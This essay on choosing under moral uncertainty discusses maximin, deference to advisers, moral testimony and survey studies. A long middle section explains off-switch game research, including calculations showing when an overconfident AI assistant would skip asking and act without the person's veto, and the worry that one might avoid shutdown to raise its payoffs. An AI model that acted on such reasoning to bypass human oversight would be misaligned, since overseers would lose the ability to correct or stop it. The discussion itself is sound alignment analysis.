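Moon would object to the use of averages much earlier. He argues that people facing residual uncertainty about which option is better have no probabilities with which to calculate an average. A common suggestion is that people with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should treat them all as equally likely. They would then have a credence of one third that the school is better, one third that it is worse and one third that the two are equally good. Moon replies that they have no more reason to think the possibilities equally likely than to think anything else about their likelihood, so they should suspend judgement about that too.

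He concludes that the person should maximize the minimum possible value, a rule called maximin. In his simplest example, if one of two options is better, it is worth 2 and the other is worth 1, and if they are equally good, each is worth some number k. Both options have the same minimum possible value, so the person may choose either.

The rule is more demanding when people can rank some of the options. Suppose the judges of a book award can't compare a magical realist novel with either of two historical novels, but can see that one historical novel is slightly better than the other. Only the better historical novel is certain not to come last, so maximin requires the judges to give it the award. By the same reasoning, the councillors must fund the hospice with the larger grant if the smaller grant is also available.

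Moon defends maximin on the grounds that it guarantees a certain value whatever the truth turns out to be, and that people need a justification for giving up a guarantee. The usual justifications for taking a risk appeal to long-run averages or to axioms that support maximizing expected value. He thinks neither is available without probabilities.

He adds a "stringency" norm for people who don't know whether they face residual ignorance or incomparability. They should work out what each case would allow. If one set of rules forbids everything the other forbids and more, they should follow the stricter set, because they will then obey both. If the novels are incomparable, and judges may choose any novel that isn't worse than another, they may choose the magical realist novel or the better historical one. If the judges are merely ignorant, maximin allows only the better historical novel. Judges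 who don't know which case they are in must therefore choose the better historical novel, even if they are almost certain that the novels are incomparable.

His objection to equal probabilities is good. The councillors' credence of one half was a stipulation, and their failure to see which project is better doesn't by itself justify that number. But it doesn't follow that they have no usable credences. They might, for instance, represent their uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

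Maximin also depends on an assumption much like the one Moon rejects. In the councillors' model, only the school's value varies, and it may fall below the hospice's, so the hospice has the better worst case and maximin requires them to fund it. If we fix the school's value at 0 and let the hospice's vary, maximin requires them to fund the school. The difference between the projects on each hypothesis is the same either way, so expected choiceworthiness still treats them as tied. Moon avoids favouring either option by assuming that the best and worst values are the same whichever option is better, because there are no grounds for thinking otherwise. But he does not accept a lack of grounds as a reason for assuming equal probabilities. He could use only the order of the options, as he does with the novels, but he would still have to assume that coming last on one hypothesis is as bad as coming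 last on another.

Using only the order causes a further problem. If the donor has already paid for the chairs, the smaller hospice is no longer available. The larger hospice might then come last, so maximin allows the councillors to fund either project. Removing an option that nobody would choose should not change what the councillors may fund, and it does not change either project's expected choiceworthiness.

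There is also a well-known general objection to maximin. Suppose that in one possibility option A is worth 0 and option B is worth 1/n, and in the other A is worth n and B is worth 1. However large n is, maximin requires us to choose B, even though with a large n, choosing A would lose us almost nothing in the first possibility and gain us an enormous amount in the second. Moon doubts that this could arise in a hard comparison, because people who can't even rank two options are unlikely to know how large the differences between them are. But the foundation's leader might have no idea how likely it is that hens matter and still know that, if they do, the hens grant is worth 38 times as much as the nets grant. Moon also argues that the mere possibility of a gain, with no probability attached, can't justify a risk. This argument is harder to answer, but if it is right, it is unclear why the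 mere possibility of a loss should settle the choice.

These rules are for people whose inquiries have ended, so they don't directly apply to the councillors' decision about whether to begin one. If we extended maximin to that decision, it would rule out any inquiry that might find nothing. The worst result of inquiring is the worst result of funding the same project now, minus the cost of the inquiry, so the councillors would have to refuse to pay for it even if they were 99 per cent sure it would succeed. Moon doesn't have to accept this, because he allows people to have credences about which kind of hard comparison they face.

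The stringency norm can't help here either. If an inquiry can remove the councillors' ignorance at a cost of 1, they should inquire and may not vote yet. If there is nothing to find, they should vote now and may not inquire. Each set of rules forbids what the other requires, so neither is stricter, and Moon accepts that his norm doesn't apply in such cases. The councillors still have to weigh a possible gain against a certain cost, which requires at least a rough estimate of q.

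## Asking a person and handing over the choice

If the councillors' estimate of q is high enough to justify an inquiry, the quickest way to inquire may be to ask somebody who knows more than they do. They could ask her which project is better, treat her answer as evidence and then vote. Or they could defer to her by agreeing in advance to fund whichever project she names. Councillors who trust her will do as she says in either case, so the difference matters only if they might want to overrule her.

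### Keeping the choice

Councillors who ask an adviser can follow any recommendation, as they would if they deferred, but they can also reject it. So if asking is free and they draw the right conclusion from the answer, deferring is never worth more than asking. The two are worth the same if the councillors would follow every recommendation anyway.

If the donor has offered chairs, voting at once is worth 1. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, the councillors should follow her whatever she says, so asking and deferring are each worth 4.5. If she is right only 52 per cent of the time, they should not change their vote even when she recommends the school, so asking is still worth 1. Deferring is worth 0.7, because half the time it commits them to a school with an expected worth of 0.4.

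Deferring can also waste what the councillors know. Suppose three of them each favour a project, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. If the councillors hand over the choice, the city gets the better project 80 per cent of the time. If they ask her and overrule her only when all three disagree with her, it gets the better project about 85 per cent of the time. Deferring would do equally well if she heard their opinions first and gave them the right weight.

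The only reasons to hand over the choice are therefore the cost of asking and the risk of mishandling the answer. An adviser may charge more to brief a council than to make the decision herself. The councillors may also be too proud to listen. If they treat an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time as no better than a coin toss, they will fund the hospice whatever she says and lose the 3.5 that her advice was worth. Councillors who know this about themselves should bind themselves to her verdict before they hear it.

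### Enoch on the risk of doing wrong

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that people are sometimes morally required to defer. According to an abstract titled *Moral Deference*, his premise is that we ought to minimize the risk of our own wrongdoing, at least when other things are equal. If someone else is more likely to be right about a moral question, acting on our own judgement increases the risk that we will wrong other people. Suppose a councillor is right about moral questions 60 per cent of the time and a colleague is right 80 per cent of the time. If the councillor votes on her own opinion instead of her colleague's, she doubles the risk of error, and other people bear the consequences. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, finds this argument especially compelling and agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless.

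In philosophical writing on moral testimony, "deference" usually means believing a moral claim purely because another person has said it. A councillor can defer in this sense and still cast her own vote. So Enoch's argument mainly supports following the better judge's answer, which the councillors can do after asking. It supports giving up the vote only if they would otherwise fail to follow an answer they ought to follow.

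Minimizing the risk of wrongdoing also differs from maximizing expected choiceworthiness, because it ignores how bad each error would be. Deferring to the adviser who is right 52 per cent of the time would reduce the councillors' risk of funding the worse project from 50 to 48 per cent, but it would lower expected choiceworthiness by 0.3. Enoch could still say that they should not defer to her, because he includes the condition that other things are equal.

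Enoch accepts that moral deference seems "fishy" and explains this by the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements, which may be missing when someone defers. We want the councillors to care about the patients' pain itself, but a councillor who funds a hospice only because an expert approved it may just care about doing the right thing in general. Enoch thinks we feel the same unease about any opaque moral evidence. If a reliable lamp lit up whenever an act was wrong, we would be uneasy about someone who lived by it, although they would not be deferring to another person. If this explanation is right, our unease concerns what the councillors feel and gives us no reason to think they would choose worse.

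### Hills on moral understanding

Alison Hills made the best-known case against deferring in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She argues that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so. She allows that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, but objects that it rarely gives them moral understanding, which is a grasp of why a moral claim is true.

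In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes this understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the hospice is better can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can conclude from the reasons that it is better, and identify the reasons once they know that it is. They can do both in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. People need practice to acquire such abilities, much as they do to learn to swim, so just being told that the hospice is better won't provide them.

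One of Hills's two reasons why understanding matters is that it helps people judge correctly in other situations. The formula for the value of information can include this benefit. Suppose the council expects to decide four similar grants after the adviser has left, and that hearing her reasons would raise the councillors' own reliability on each from 50 to 60 per cent. By the earlier formula, 5(2r − 1), that improvement is worth 1 per grant, so they should be willing to pay up to 4 more for her reasons than for her verdict alone.

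The other reason is that understanding allows people to act well, and not only rightly. Hills thinks that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone told him to do so was right does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. She argues that a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommended it acts for a good reason, and that someone who follows moral advice can too.

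Even if Hills is right about moral worth, the councillors should hesitate to give it much weight here. The dying patients would suffer if the councillors chose badly, and it would be self-absorbed to accept a greater risk of that to make their own vote more admirable. Hills herself allows that some people should find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it. She compares them to drinkers who lack self-control. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who could not stop at one should not try to do the same. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, likewise suggests that deferring could be less than ideal and still almost always be the right thing to do when people could not find the answer themselves without substantial sacrifice.

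*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that there is a special problem with moral testimony. Sliwa points out that people rely on it whenever they take moral advice. In one of her examples, a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money for their wedding from the richer set of parents. Their financial interest in the answer gives them good reason to trust the friend's judgement over their own. Some people are also better at applying a particular moral concept because they have had more practice, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

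Sliwa explains the cases that seem troubling differently. When a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her, it disturbs us that he needed to ask. Nobody would think less of a councillor for not knowing how a hospice compares with a music school. But according to Hills, Sliwa also thinks we can't reasonably expect to find a reliable source on a question as controversial as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Many hard comparisons are controversial too, so her defence of moral advice may not help the councillors much.

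Knutzen takes a position between the two sides. He thinks how people maintain a moral belief matters more than how they acquire it. A student who accepts a professor's moral conclusion in class, and later thinks it through, has done nothing worrying. It would be disappointing if the student still had no other basis for the belief twenty years later. On this view, councillors who have to vote tonight can follow the adviser and ask her to explain her reasoning next week.

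### The off-switch game

Unlike these arguments, a model from research on artificial intelligence shows the councillors how much handing over a choice is worth. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies whether a robot would have an incentive to let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has an incentive to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The paper examines what changes if the robot aims to give the person what she wants but is uncertain what that is.

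The game has two players, the robot and the person, who receive the same payoff. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only credences about it. The robot moves first and has three options. The person gets a move only if the robot waits for her.

| Robot's move | Person's move | Payoff to both |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | None | U |
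| Switch itself off | None | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | Allow it | U |
| Propose the action and wait | Switch the robot off | 0 |

A rational person allows the action if U is zero or more and switches the robot off if U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for her decision is then at least as good for the robot, in expectation, as acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot gives some credence to the action being good for her and some to its being bad.

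To see why, first compare waiting with acting at once. If the action is good, she allows it and the result is the same. If it is bad, she prevents it, and the payoff is 0 instead of a loss. The gain from waiting is therefore the expected loss that her veto avoids:

Gain over acting = P(U < 0) × average size of the loss when U < 0

By the same reasoning, the robot's gain from waiting rather than switching itself off is the probability that the action is good multiplied by its average benefit when it is good. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of the two gains, because that is how much waiting improves on the better alternative. Neither gain can be negative, and both are positive if U could be either positive or negative.

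Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem about free information. Their result depends on the person's decision being connected to U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to wait for her, because waiting would give it a mixture of U and 0, whose expected value is never higher than that of the better option between acting and switching off.

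The councillors' problem has the same structure, where the action is funding the school instead of the hospice. The gain from deferring to someone who knows the answer therefore equals the value of perfect information, which is 5 without the chairs and 4.5 with them.

### Booking a hotel for Alice

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrated it with Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Neth's version of the example, Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10, the midpoint of that range. If Rob asks Alice first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves the hotel, which is then worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she rejects it and the value is 0, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30, or 18. Asking is better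 by 8 because her veto avoids a 40 per cent chance of a bad booking, with an average loss of 20.

Neth also considers a more confident Rob, which thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. Rob still does better by deferring, as the theorem guarantees, but only by 0.5.

The gain falls so sharply because confidence makes a loss both less likely and smaller. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between −L and G, and G is at least as large as L, the probability of a loss is L/(L + G) and the average loss is L/2. This gives:

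Gain from deferring = L² / (2(L + G))

The range is 100 units wide in both cases, but the worst possible loss is a quarter as large in the second, so the gain from deferring is a sixteenth as large. The theorem assumes that deferring doesn't itself reduce value. If interrupting Alice loses 1 unit of value, Rob should still ask her in the first case but book the hotel without asking in the second.

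### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose that Alice gives the wrong verdict with probability e, however much is at stake. She rejects some hotels that she would have enjoyed and approves some that she will regret. If she made no errors, deferring would give the first Rob 18 on average. Her errors lose a fraction e of that 18 and incur a fraction e of the expected loss of 8, so deferring is worth 18 − 26e. This is more than the 10 from booking at once only if e is below 8/26, or about 31 per cent. For the confident Rob, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is more than the 40 from booking at once only if e is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

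| | Value between −40 and 60 | Value between −10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 40 |
| Defer, Alice never wrong | 18 | 40.5 |
| Defer, Alice wrong 1% of the time | 17.74 | 40.09 |
| Defer, Alice wrong 5% of the time | 16.7 | 38.45 |
| Highest error rate at which deferring is worthwhile | 31% | 1.2% |

In general, when acting at once is better than doing nothing, the highest error rate at which an agent should still defer to a person is the expected loss from bad outcomes divided by the sum of that loss and the expected benefit from good ones. An agent that sees little chance of harm should therefore tolerate very few mistakes from the person who holds the veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do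 and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

Neth uses the confident Rob to argue that uncertainty about what people want does not guarantee that a machine will defer to them. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or giving a misleading answer for strategic reasons. An error rate above 1.2 per cent would be hard to rule out, and for any error rate above zero, Rob would do better to book without asking if he were confident enough.

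Asking and deferring also differ in value in this case. If Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7 to Rob. Asking her and then choosing for himself is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. If she says no, the probability that she would really enjoy the hotel is still about 16 per cent, and the possible benefits are so much larger than the possible losses that booking has an expected value of about 2.8. If her error rate were below the threshold of 1.2 per cent, a no would make booking a bad choice, so asking and deferring would have the same result.

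Neth accepts that Rob is rational, by its own credences, not to defer to someone who is likely to mislead it, but those credences might be badly wrong. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want. If people can send misleading signals, the designers must instead make sure that Rob starts with reasonable credences about what people want, which may be just as difficult. Proud councillors raise the same problem, because they can validly calculate that the adviser isn't worth following even when they were too confident to begin with.

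The threshold of 1.2 per cent may be too strict for Alice, though, because people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the probability that she allows the action rise smoothly with its value:

Probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The larger β is, the more random her decisions are. If β is 2, she is wrong 27 per cent of the time when the hotel would make a difference of 2 to her, but less than 1 per cent of the time when it would make a difference of 10. With the confident Rob's credences, she would be wrong about 2.8 per cent of the time overall, more than twice the threshold. Yet deferring to her would be worth about 40.44, still more than booking at once, because nearly all her mistakes would be minor. Rob therefore needs to know how serious her mistakes are as well as how often she makes them.

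### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant should sometimes act without waiting, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

In their main example, someone wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0, and if somebody runs it, the payoffs are:

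| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from its waiting. She should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an average payoff of 1 over the four cases. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code. Running old code can do little damage, and when the assistant waits, she can infer that the code is new.

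Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss, even if neither knows all the facts. The same is true if one side can tell the other everything it has observed. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and the average payoff would rise to 2.

Better communication can make an assistant less willing to defer, as Garber and colleagues show with a game. The assistant makes one of three observations. After either of the two rare ones, acting in the wrong circumstances would give a very low payoff. After the common one, acting is usually fine. If the assistant can send no information, the best joint plan is for it always to wait, with an average payoff of 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, the best plan is to wait after a rare observation, telling the person which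 one it was, and to act at once after the common one. The average payoff rises to 9.75, but if each rare observation has a probability of 5 per cent, the assistant waits only 10 per cent of the time. With a third message, it can report every observation and go back to always waiting.

We can't judge an arrangement by how often one side defers. If a council's staff may send it only a one-word recommendation, they might bring it fewer decisions, and they might be right to do so. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside examples built to produce them. They also warn that a model's payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, in which case an assistant that avoids being switched off in order to increase those payoffs could still be a cause for concern.

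### From hotels to moral comparisons

The same calculation gives the gain from deferring whether the uncertainty is about Alice's tastes or about morality. The councillors can use it if they have credences about how much better or worse the school is and can estimate how often the adviser is wrong.

It is much harder to justify the assumption that the person with the veto knows which option is better. Alice is a good judge of whether she would enjoy a hotel, and Rob can find out how often she is wrong by asking her after each stay. The adviser has no comparable authority on how much a painful death matters, and the councillors will never find out whether she was right. They could check her judgement on easier moral questions, or see whether irrelevant details change her answers, but someone can pass both tests and still be unreliable about hard comparisons.

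The adviser's mistakes may also be more serious than Alice's. Alice rarely makes mistakes when the stakes are high because she easily notices large differences in her own enjoyment. In the councillors' model, one project is better by 10, but the difference is still hard to see. For moral comparisons, it is therefore safer to assume that errors are just as likely when the stakes are high as when they are low, and to use the stricter thresholds.

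The person in the off-switch game can only allow the action or prevent it. She cannot reply that neither option seems better to her, which an honest adviser might say about the hospice and the school.

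## When the person asked also finds the comparison hard

If the adviser says that neither project seems better to her, the councillors may still press her to name one. If she gives in and names the school, how they should interpret her answer depends on how she reached it.

She may have had a leaning she thought too weak to mention. She may have picked a project arbitrarily, as people do when pressed for an answer. Or she may have made what Chang calls a commitment, which isn't evidence of how the projects compared before she spoke.

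| Source of her answer | Credence that the school is better | School's expected choiceworthiness | Best choice if the chairs are on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement, right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 8 | School |
| Faint leaning, right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 2 | School |
| Arbitrary pick | 0.5 | 0 | Larger hospice |
| Fresh commitment | 0.5 | 0 | Larger hospice |

The councillors usually can't tell where a forced answer came from. If they think a leaning, an arbitrary pick and a commitment are equally likely to have produced it, their credence that the school is better should rise only to about 0.53. The school is then worth about 0.7 and the larger hospice 1, so her answer shouldn't change their vote.

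### Letting the adviser abstain

Suppose the adviser has a clear view on 40 per cent of such questions, and her clear views are right 90 per cent of the time. If she has to answer every question, she picks at random on the rest and is right 66 per cent of the time overall. With the chairs on offer, consulting her is then worth 1.1. If she can abstain, consulting her is worth 1.4, because the councillors follow her when she has a view and otherwise take the chairs. If she had a clear view only 10 per cent of the time, consulting her would be worth nothing if she had to answer, but 0.35 if she could abstain. Without the chairs, letting her abstain adds nothing to the value of her advice on this vote, because the two projects are tied when she has no view and the councillors lose nothing by following a random pick.

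They can also learn from "I cannot say" how much is at stake. Suppose they think the school's advantage over the hospice is equally likely to be anywhere between −20 and 20, and that the adviser notices any difference larger than 4. Before they ask her, learning the exact difference is worth 5. If she can't rank the projects, the difference must be between −4 and 4, and learning it is worth only 1. They also know that any top-up worth more than 4 would make the hospice the better project.

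The adviser's abstention may instead suggest that there is nothing to find. Suppose the councillors start with a credence, q, of 0.5 that an inquiry could settle the matter. If it could, the adviser forms a view 80 per cent of the time, and if it couldn't, she forms one only 10 per cent of the time. When she says that she can't rank the projects, q falls to about 0.18. A conclusive inquiry is then worth 0.9, so the councillors shouldn't pay 1 for it.

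If they force her to answer, q stays at 0.5, because she would name each project half the time whether or not there was something to find. There is a 15 per cent chance that she has named the wrong project and an inquiry would reveal it. The inquiry is then worth 1.5, so they should pay for it. Some of the time they will be checking an answer she made up. These figures assume that she abstains more often when there is nothing to find. An adviser who abstains as often either way, perhaps because she dislikes responsibility, tells them nothing about q.

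### A robot that learns from choices

In the original off-switch game, the person could always say whether she wanted the robot to act. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) change the game so that the robot has to learn what she wants from her past choices, some of which may be mistakes.

In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other doesn't and sends a message about it. Here the person knows her own utility function, which gives each option's value to her, and her message is a list of choices between pairs of options. In one example the options are risottos with different amounts of butter, and she chooses 6.5 units of butter over 3.5, 7 over 5, and so on. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the utility functions she might have and updates it by Bayes' rule.

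It then considers a new recipe and the best one she already knows. As in the original game, it can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her, and both players get the same payoff. If it does nothing or she switches it off, she keeps the old recipe.

A rational person always picks the option with the higher utility. A noisy person makes a random error about each option before comparing them. The probability that she picks x over y is:

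P(picks x) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 × σ))

Here u is her utility, σ is the typical size of her errors, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If σ is 1, she picks the better option 76 per cent of the time when it is better by 1, and 98 per cent when it is better by 3.

Benavoli and colleagues prove four results about when the robot should defer.

| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain of them |
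|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring ties with the better of the other two actions | Deferring is always optimal |
| Noisy person | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if it is worth at least as much as acting or doing nothing |

If the robot is certain that the new recipe is better by 1, and the person would approve it 76 per cent of the time, making it at once is worth 1 and deferring is worth 0.76. Deferring is worth less because she can't tell the robot anything it doesn't already believe, and she may reject the recipe by mistake. This holds even if the robot's belief is false, as long as it treats its estimate of her utilities as exact.

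A simulation illustrates this. Each of its 1,000 runs drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it with σ at 1, and calculated what the robot should do. The simulation compared four ways of forming the robot's beliefs. One used only the most probable utility function, much as an ordinary neural network gives a single prediction. The other three used a full probability distribution, approximated to different degrees. The robot with the single estimate never deferred. The other three sometimes did, and their decisions differed little from each other.

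The proof guarantees this result for the single estimate, so the simulation isn't independent evidence about real people or machines. Benavoli and colleagues also interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, because they assume the robot will propose an improvement whenever it can. But a robot that does nothing also fails to defer, and it leaves the person's situation unchanged.

### A person with two sets of values

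So far the person has had a single ranking, even if she sometimes misjudged it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same researchers, models her as having two utility functions that can conflict. Each time she has to choose between options she can't rank, she combines the two functions using a new weight, drawn from a distribution around her usual one.

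Suppose the adviser is like this. One of her sets of values gives priority to relieving pain, and by those values the hospice is better by 10. The other gives priority to education, and by those values the school is better by 10. On average she gives them equal weight. Let d₁ and d₂ be the advantage of option A over option B by each set of values, t her average weight on the first set, and τ the typical amount by which the weight varies. Then, approximately:

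P(picks A) = Φ((t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|))

The numerator is A's average advantage. The denominator measures how much that advantage changes with her weight, so it is large when her two sets of values disagree. If they agree exactly about the size of the advantage, the denominator is zero and she always picks the better option. With t at 0.5, τ at 0.1, and chairs that add 1 to the hospice's value under both sets of values, she would choose as follows.

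| Comparison | Advantage by first values | Advantage by second values | Average advantage | How often she picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger hospice or hospice | +1 | +1 | +1 | 100% |
| Larger hospice or school | +11 | −9 | +1 | 69% |
| Hospice or school | +10 | −10 | 0 | 50% |

The larger hospice has an average advantage of 1 over both the hospice and the school. She never hesitates about the first comparison, but if someone repeats the second, she chooses the school almost a third of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single ranking will take those choices for mistakes, though she has not misjudged anything. If it is also certain of her average weights, it will conclude that the larger hospice is better by 1 and that deferring to her is worth only 0.69. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forcing a rational person to choose between options she can't compare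 makes her look irrational and gives a confident robot a reason not to defer to her.

The robot cannot tell from these choices whether the adviser has two sets of values or, as the ignorance view holds, a complete ranking that she sometimes misjudges. If her errors were the same size in every comparison, she would sometimes choose the smaller hospice over the larger one, which she never does. But a person may judge two hospices much more accurately than a hospice and a school, just as a diner may compare two pies more precisely than a pie and a sorbet. Such a person could have a complete ranking and still produce all three percentages in the table.

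Anyone who infers values from behaviour faces this difficulty. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler models of human choice can't rule out even the hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that the usual models assume people can rank everything. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers without letting them say that they can't compare the two, and Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure flawed from the start. The harm depends on how often people meet pairs they can't compare. Forcing them to choose does no damage when they can see that one answer is better in every respect.

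### Deferring to someone who may say "neither"

Benavoli and colleagues address this problem by letting the person report that she can't compare two options. The robot then scores each action separately under each of her utility functions. One action dominates another if it scores at least as high under every function and higher under at least one. They find that if the person is rational, no other action dominates deferring, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If she is noisy and the robot is certain, some other action always dominates deferring. If she is noisy and the robot is uncertain, whether another action dominates deferring depends on the case.

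This guarantee is weaker than the one for a rational person with a single ranking, where deferring was at least as good as anything else the robot could do. Here, no other action dominates deferring, but the same may be true of other actions. Suppose a robot knows both of the adviser's sets of values and has to choose between the hospice and the school. If it defers, she can't rank them and keeps the hospice, which is the status quo. Imposing the school on her is also undominated, since the school is better by one of her scores. The result therefore permits the robot to defer but gives it no reason to prefer that to imposing the school.

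Even a small penalty for asking can make deferring impermissible. If asking her lowers both scores by 1, deferring scores worse on both than keeping the hospice. Benavoli and colleagues prove a similar result for a person with a single ranking. When messages carry a penalty, a robot that has no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person, while an uncertain robot defers to her only if her answer is worth at least as much as the penalty for the extra message. They advise people who value their supervision of a robot not to penalize it for asking.

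Benavoli and colleagues also restrict the result about dominance to cases where one option is better than the other by both of the person's utility functions, and it can fail in other cases. Suppose a robot could replace the hospice with a project that it thinks is equally likely to be 10 better by the adviser's first utility function and 1 worse by her second, or the reverse. Replacing the hospice at once has an expected gain of 4.5 by both. If the robot defers, the adviser finds out which is true and sees that her utility functions disagree. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she keeps the status quo unless the new option is better by both, so she keeps the hospice and the gain is 0 by both. Acting without her therefore dominates deferring, even though she is perfectly rational.

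This gap is awkward because the guarantee covers only the cases she finds easy. She might close it by telling the robot beforehand to accept such gambles on her behalf, but the robot would then be following a general instruction instead of waiting for her verdict on the case.

### What people say about hard comparisons

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested whether people make the judgements that the small-improvement argument relies on. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. In their first study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and another 97 compared careers at two law firms. Each person could answer that the first career was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. Participants then repeated the comparison with two extra holidays added to a legal career, and then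 compared that career with and without the holidays.

Of those who at first said "neither better nor worse", 79 per cent gave the same answer about the lawyer and the artist after the improvement, but only 10 per cent did so about the two law firms. In a second study, 60 per cent of those who at first had no preference between doing sport and going out with friends still had none after the improvement, while 77 per cent of those who had no preference between two fitness clubs switched to the one with a small incentive. So people treat the two kinds of comparison differently, as the small-improvement argument leads us to expect.

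Fewer people accepted the whole argument. In the lawyer and artist group, 42 of the 99 people began with "neither better nor worse". Of these, 33 repeated it after the improvement, and 20 of the 33 then said the legal career with the extra holidays was better than the same career without them. The corresponding share in the sport study was 71 per cent. Messerli and Reuter describe these people as violating transitivity, though that is true only if they meant "neither better nor worse" literally.

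The results may not count against the ignorance view. Participants couldn't answer "I don't know", so anyone who was unsure had to claim more than they believed. Messerli and Reuter reply that people would be unlikely to remain unsure of their own preferences after one option had improved. That would be right if the options had been nearly equal, but a small improvement doesn't resolve uncertainty about a large difference, as with the donor's chairs. The ignorance view therefore predicts the answers that most people gave.

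In a third study, Messerli and Reuter tried to separate incomparability from looser kinds of comparability, such as parity. Of 155 people, 71 had no preference between careers as a lawyer and an architect. On average, those 71 wanted about nine extra days of holiday added to one career before they would choose it. Messerli and Reuter argued that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would choose the improved one only for the sake of the holidays, so those who cared more about holidays would need fewer extra days. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how important people rated holidays and how many days they wanted, and concluded that the careers were roughly comparable. But even if the careers are comparable, someone who values each day more should need fewer days to make up a given difference between them. The lack of correlation may only mean that the ratings are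 a poor measure of what a day is worth to someone.

A follow-up gives more reason not to take "neither better nor worse" literally. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked people to name two drinks, events or courses of study that they couldn't rank, then offered a 5 per cent discount on one. Among those who still had no preference, 15 of 21 said the discounted drink was neither better nor worse than the same drink at full price. Of other people asked only that question, 85 per cent said the discounted drink was better. Perhaps the first group meant that the discount was too small to matter, or were repeating their previous answer.

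The same paper asked whether it would be appropriate to decide by flipping a coin.

| Choice | Hard comparison | Options seen as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 11 of 21 said yes | 21 of 33 |
| Events | 11 of 14 | 18 of 24 |
| Courses of study | 15 of 29 | 14 of 25 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. The importance of the choice had a clearer effect. About 75 per cent accepted a coin flip to choose a country to live in for a year, but only 50 per cent did for 25 years. The results don't refute Chang, because the choices were hypothetical and her claim is about whether people should flip a coin. But they suggest that willingness to flip a coin is a poor test of whether a comparison is hard, let alone why.

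### Paying to put off a choice

Choices with real money might be more revealing. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006 treating two options as incomparable for someone who will pay a small amount to postpone the choice. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, because either option will do.

However, someone who is merely ignorant may have good reason to give something up for a delay. The councillors would give up anything less than 5 to postpone the vote if they expected to learn which project was better in the meantime. Willingness to do this can therefore be evidence against indifference, but it doesn't show whether the person is ignorant of which option is better or the options are incomparable. People might also give something up for time to make a commitment, or because they hate deciding.

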